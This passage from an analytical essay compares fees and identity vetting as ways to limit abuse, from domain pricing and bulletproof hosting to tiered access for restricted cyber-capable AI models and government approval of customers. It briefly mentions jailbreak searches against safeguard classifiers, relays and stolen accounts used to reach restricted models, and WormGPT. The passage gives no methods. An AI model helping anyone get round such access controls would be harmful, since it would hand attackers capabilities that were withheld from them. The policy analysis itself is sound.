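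In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, again to reduce spam and automated accounts. This could have been a good test, because a dollar is ten times the average price of an X verification code and users in other countries didn't have to pay. X does not appear to have published a comparison of abuse by new users in those two countries and elsewhere.

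In 2010 Google introduced a one-time $5 fee for developers who publish extensions, small programs that add features to its Chrome browser. Google said the fee would help limit malicious developer accounts. In 2020 the security company Awake found a group of more than 70 malicious extensions in Chrome's extension store, which users had downloaded over 30 million times. Even if each extension had needed its own account, the fees would have come to about $400. The fee may have discouraged people from uploading thousands of worthless extensions, but it was trivial for anyone who expected to spy on millions of users.

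Google charges app developers $25 to join its Play store, and Apple charges $99 a year. Google reported that it banned 158,000 developer accounts from Play in 2024. At $25 each, their owners would have lost about $4 million in fees, so the fee works as a small deposit that many people were willing to risk. Comparing the two stores wouldn't isolate the effect of Apple's higher price, because the companies also review apps and verify developers differently.

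### Hosting for which criminals pay extra

Some companies rent out servers and ignore complaints about what their customers do with them. Criminals call this bulletproof hosting. It usually costs more than an ordinary server of the same quality.

In *Platforms in Everything* (2019), Noroozian and colleagues studied one such company, MaxiDed, using records seized by the Dutch police. The records showed real orders and payments, whereas most studies of criminal markets have to rely on advertised prices. MaxiDed had become a marketplace where other merchants offered servers and stated what kinds of abuse they would allow. Customers paid a premium for servers on which merchants allowed abuse, but MaxiDed itself made only modest profits.

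In web hosting, a menu of options separates buyers by intent because the options differ in something that mainly abusers want. An honest shop has no reason to pay extra for a host that ignores complaints. Suppose an ordinary server costs $50 a month and one from a host that ignores complaints costs $70. The shop chooses the ordinary server, but a phisher pays the extra $20 if he expects to lose more than that each month from ordinary hosts closing his sites.

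If ordinary hosts raised their price to $60, the shop would pay $10 more or leave, and the phisher would stay on the tolerant server. If ordinary hosts enforced their rules more strictly instead, he would be willing to pay more for that server, and the shop would pay nothing extra. Similarly, WormGPT's customers paid for an AI tool because it didn't refuse their requests.

The premium shows that these buyers can afford more than the ordinary price, but not what share of criminals they make up. Others use hijacked servers, or sign up with ordinary hosts and move when they lose an account.

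### Which abuse responded to price

Abusers who needed many cheap, interchangeable things responded most clearly to price. Phishers chose discounted domains, and spammers left .cn when registering a domain there became more expensive and required more paperwork. Abusers who needed only one account or server, or who expected a large return from it, mostly paid.

| Market | Charge | What abusers did | What the evidence leaves open |
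|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Discounts of up to about $13 | Bought more where discounts were larger, as honest customers did | Whether the discounts created new phishing |
| .cn domains | From about 15 cents to about $10 | Moved to .ru | How much was due to new paperwork |
| Fake accounts | From a few cents to about $5 per code | Used cheaper numbers where they could | How much abuse higher prices prevent |
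| Email | Computing time (proposed) | Never tested on a large scale | Whether a sender's record could identify spammers |
| Blue ticks | $8 a month | Impostors paid | What the fee did to networks of automated accounts |
| Browser extensions | $5 once | Published malicious extensions anyway | How many developers the fee deterred |
| Bulletproof hosting | A premium over ordinary hosting | Paid it | What cheaper criminals do instead |

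Researchers did not show in any of these cases that price alone reduced total abuse, partly because sellers seldom change only the price. China added paperwork, Google changed which phone numbers it accepted, and Twitter added a review when it resumed selling its tick. Fees also vary with other things that affect abuse. For example, an expensive domain ending may attract few phishers because its registry also checks buyers carefully.

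Researchers also count only the domains that reach blocklists and the extensions that someone catches, so a well-policed seller can appear to have more abuse than a careless one. They usually can't see whether an abuser paid with his own money. A criminal with a stolen card might choose an expensive domain because someone else is paying, and he would then appear to value it highly.

Substitutes are harder to find in AI than in these markets. A spammer who left .cn could use a .ru domain just as well, and later could choose from hundreds of other endings. Only a few companies sell the most capable AI models. If they all charged more, a criminal who needed one couldn't switch to an equally good, cheaper rival, though he could still use a relay or stolen access, or wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Higher prices might therefore prevent more abuse in AI than they did for domain names,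 but they would also leave honest customers with fewer alternatives.

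## Case evidence: how AI companies decide who gets the most capable models

Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions at the same price. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, which blocks most requests that could help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer blocks, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is open only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. AI companies worry most about misuse in hacking and biology, so if they thought a higher price could keep malicious customers out, they would probably charge one here.

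### What restricted models cost

Anthropic has published these prices since April 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Month | Who could buy it | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Members of two Anthropic programmes | 25 | 125 |
| Mythos 5 | June | Selected defenders of critical software | 10 | 50 |
| Fable 5 | June | Anyone | 10 | 50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted customers | 8 | 40 |
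| Fable 5.2 | November | Anyone | 8 | 40 |

Mythos Preview was by far the most expensive model, but Anthropic chose its customers before price mattered. According to WaveSpeedAI's *Mythos Pricing and Access*, a guide for corporate buyers, members paid these rates only after using up free credits, and nobody else could buy the model at any price.

Anthropic then cut the price by 60% for Mythos 5, while planning to admit more customers. CloudZero reports that Fable and Mythos prices fell by a further 20% in November. Anthropic described the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a step towards bringing advanced AI to as many users as possible. It has not presented any of these prices as a way to limit access.

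Anthropic may price by cost, and the two versions presumably cost about the same to run, so the equal prices don't prove that it considered and rejected a higher price for Mythos. But a higher price would probably have kept out the wrong people, because in Gervais and Zhou's comparison, a thief could afford ten times as much per search as an outside defender.

### What customers have to prove

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the company's current system of three access tiers on 6 October 2026. The tiers replaced Project Glasswing, which had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and a second programme, which had relaxed the safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams.

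All three tiers include the same models. They differ in which tasks the safeguards allow and in what applicants have to prove, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the guide for applicants, explains:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Authorised break-in tests of critical systems such as power grids |
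| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team access doesn't meet |
| Most users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; the US government takes part |

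Anthropic lists no fee for any of the programme's three tiers and described an earlier version as free. Members pay the ordinary price for tokens. An independent researcher can apply for Defense access with a passport and a $20 monthly subscription, although using Mythos on that plan costs extra. A company that can't show a record of security testing can't get Red Team access at any price.

Honest applicants can easily supply much of the evidence, which an impostor would struggle to fake. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. An established firm already has these, but a criminal would have to spend a year building a company or take over a real one.

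Other membership conditions make stolen or resold access less useful. Members have to replace their API keys, the credentials their programs use to reach the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from Defense members. Approval covers only a member's own security work. A firm that wants to use the models for clients needs separate permission, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model. A member that ran a relay would therefore be breaking the rules.

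Anthropic also keeps members' data to look for misuse. For Mythos models, it keeps the data for 30 days by default, though some organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this.

Customers outside the programme get models that, in Anthropic's words, "block most cyber work". Fable 5 launched with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In tests where no one tried to evade them, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards on almost any request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one.

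Anthropic doubts that it can prevent every such method, and aims to make the remaining ones slow and expensive to use. This makes access less valuable to attackers, which a higher price can't do. It also burdens honest customers whose requests look dangerous.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI began a similar programme in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone preparing to attack it. Because the request looks the same in both cases, OpenAI considers who is asking.

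In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse security work less often. The company reserves that model for the highest tiers and warns that customers who don't let it keep their data may face limits (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

OpenAI later launched Daybreak, which has two levels. Blue uses the company's main models for common defensive work, and Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that the company had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces by September.

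OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and both chose to vet people before giving them access to the most dangerous model capabilities, while selling most other things by the token. This suggests that both companies find vetting workable and that neither expects to lose too many customers because of it. It is weaker evidence that vetting prevents more misuse than a price would, because both companies also had reputations to protect and faced scrutiny from the same government.

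### Promote, manage or deny

Ee, Covino and colleagues had proposed a framework for such decisions in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They call their strategy differential access: developers should shape who gets AI hacking capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. They describe three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

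- Promote access: make lower-risk capabilities widely available and encourage defenders to use them.
- Manage access: give riskier capabilities to users according to who they are and what they need.
- Deny by default: withhold the most dangerous capabilities from everyone except a few vetted defenders.

Under all three, defenders come first, so that they can prepare before attackers get similar capabilities.

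Anthropic moved from the third approach towards the second with Mythos. In the spring it sold the model only to chosen partners, explaining that no developer it knew of had built safeguards both strong and precise enough for a general release. By October, any security team could apply for access. Anthropic's free scans of open-source software are an example of the first approach.

This framework, unlike a price list, lets a developer treat a hospital's security team differently from a gang that extorts hospitals, even if both value a tool equally, provided the developer can tell them apart.

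### Identifying defenders first, then charging them less

Once a provider has identified honest customers, it can lower the price for them alone. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and support for defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. It wanted them to use the access within six months. If the whole sum were split equally among 2,000 organisations, the number OpenAI had already approved, each would get $500,000. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company offered $35 million in credits for open-source security.

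This is price discrimination by verified status, like a student discount. The earlier contract search is worth $20 to a thief and $2 to an outside defender, so a list price of $5 keeps out only the defender. Cutting the price to $1 for everyone would bring in the defender but also save the thief $4. If the provider can verify the defender, it can charge him $1 and refuse to run the search for the thief.

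Credits also give honest customers a reason to identify themselves. Suppose 1,000 honest people and ten malicious ones want help with hacking tasks, and 900 of the honest ones apply for verification to get credits. The malicious share of unverified users rises from 1% to 9%. The provider can then block unverified requests more strictly while inconveniencing far fewer honest people.

The discount gives thieves more reason to pose as defenders. A thief who succeeds gains $19 per search at the discounted price, compared with $15 at the list price. Free credits for startups already supply part of the relay market, and credits for defenders could do the same if the checks were weak.

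OpenAI also has commercial reasons to be generous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credits will cost the company less than $1 billion if its prices exceed its computing costs, and they may win customers who stay after the credits run out. A week later, OpenAI waived its $15 monthly licence fee for American government users and halved their usage charges, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). That discount also depends on the customer's status, but it covers ordinary office work as well as cyber defence.

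### When the government approved the customers

In June 2026 the US government began to influence who could buy the newest models. An executive order early that month had asked companies to voluntarily let the government review models before release, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the order gave the government no official role in approving them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone. Nationality is also a poor guide to intent, so the order excluded Anthropic's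 foreign engineers but would have let American criminals keep using Fable 5.

The dispute concerned a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions. Fatimah (2026) noted in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* that it was unclear how they would be chosen.

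Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) describes how OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. About 20 customers got access at first.

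The strongest version, Sol, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, well below the $10 and $50 Anthropic had set for Fable 5. A customer who wasn't on the list couldn't get access by offering to pay more.

Both companies objected to the arrangement while complying with it. OpenAI said that government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from businesses, cyberdefenders and foreign partners. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the company didn't see the arrangement as sustainable. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

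Critics were harsher. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026), the Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, Representative Lori Trahan complained that political appointees were choosing customers company by company, with no law or oversight. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said he had reviewed an analysis of Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones.

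Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, argued that the country had had an informal licensing system without consistent rules since Mythos. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Chilson, a former technology official, predicted that companies would compete for political favours instead of customers.

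The administration worried that hostile states and criminals might use the models to attack critical networks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington but agreed that Mythos had advanced hacking abilities. A government may also know things about an applicant that a company doesn't, such as links to a foreign intelligence service. That is a reason to consult the government about the riskiest customers, as Anthropic now does for its Specialized tier, but it doesn't explain why applicants shouldn't know the criteria.

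### The case against vetting, and the replies

Opponents of vetting say that it leaves defenders without tools while attackers use other models. Freelance testers, for example, can't apply for Anthropic's Red Team tier, even though attackers can use open-weight models without anyone's permission. OpenAI itself wrote in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

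Anthropic replies that many defenders need only the results. Its Claude Security service uses Mythos to scan a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never prompts Mythos directly, so he can't ask it to write an attack. This is more useful to someone repairing his own software than to a tester who has to show that a break-in is possible.

Approval may also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that its writer's work was blocked in the morning and he had approval by the afternoon. This was one researcher's experience under the earlier programme, and Red Team reviews now take longer than Anthropic's two-week target.

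Others object to giving private companies so much discretion. Anthropic publishes its criteria, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval, and the company can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It also sells its own security product while deciding which other security companies may build products on Mythos. OpenAI's answer is to use clear, objective criteria and automate the checks over time. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. Neither step provides an independent appeal, and the events of June suggest that letting a government decide wouldn't automatically provide one either.

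The privacy objection is that security specialists must accept closer monitoring to get models with fewer filters, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) puts it. Their requests may describe unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to anyone who stole the records. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on data it retains for safety, logs every time a person looks at the data, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days. It is also developing a system that would let eligible customers store the data on infrastructure they control. That would reduce the risk of a leak from Anthropic, but automated monitoring would continue.

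Someone may pass the checks and misuse the access later, or a criminal may take over an approved account. Anthropic's limits on users, short-lived keys and monitoring are meant to contain these risks. Even imperfect checks can screen out malicious users better than a price does.

The earlier example had 1,000 honest buyers and ten malicious ones who each do 3,000 of harm. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 5% of honest buyers, regardless of how much they value access, and catches 80% of malicious ones. If everyone who passes gets free access, honest buyers receive 47,500 of value and the two remaining malicious buyers do 6,000 of harm. Welfare is then 41,500 before the cost of the checks, however much malicious buyers would pay. With the best price instead of a check, welfare is 48,000 if malicious buyers' valuations are low, 24,500 if they match honest buyers' and 20,000 if they are high.

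Even a check that caught a quarter of the malicious buyers would do slightly better than the best price in the matched case. But these figures assume that an approved attacker does no more harm than he would have without vetting. He might do more if the provider watches approved customers less closely, and less if it can trace the attack to him.

### Published results

The most detailed figures describe what approved defenders have found. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data comes from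 a survey of a limited number of partners.

Those numbers are large, but finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and some of the partners would have found flaws with other tools. Two days after announcing the new tiers, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it rejects or how often approved users break the rules. Even those figures would miss much of the checks' effect. A rejected applicant may be an honest tester with poor paperwork, and an approved user who follows the rules might have done so without the checks. Neither figure would include criminals who saw the request for a passport and never applied.
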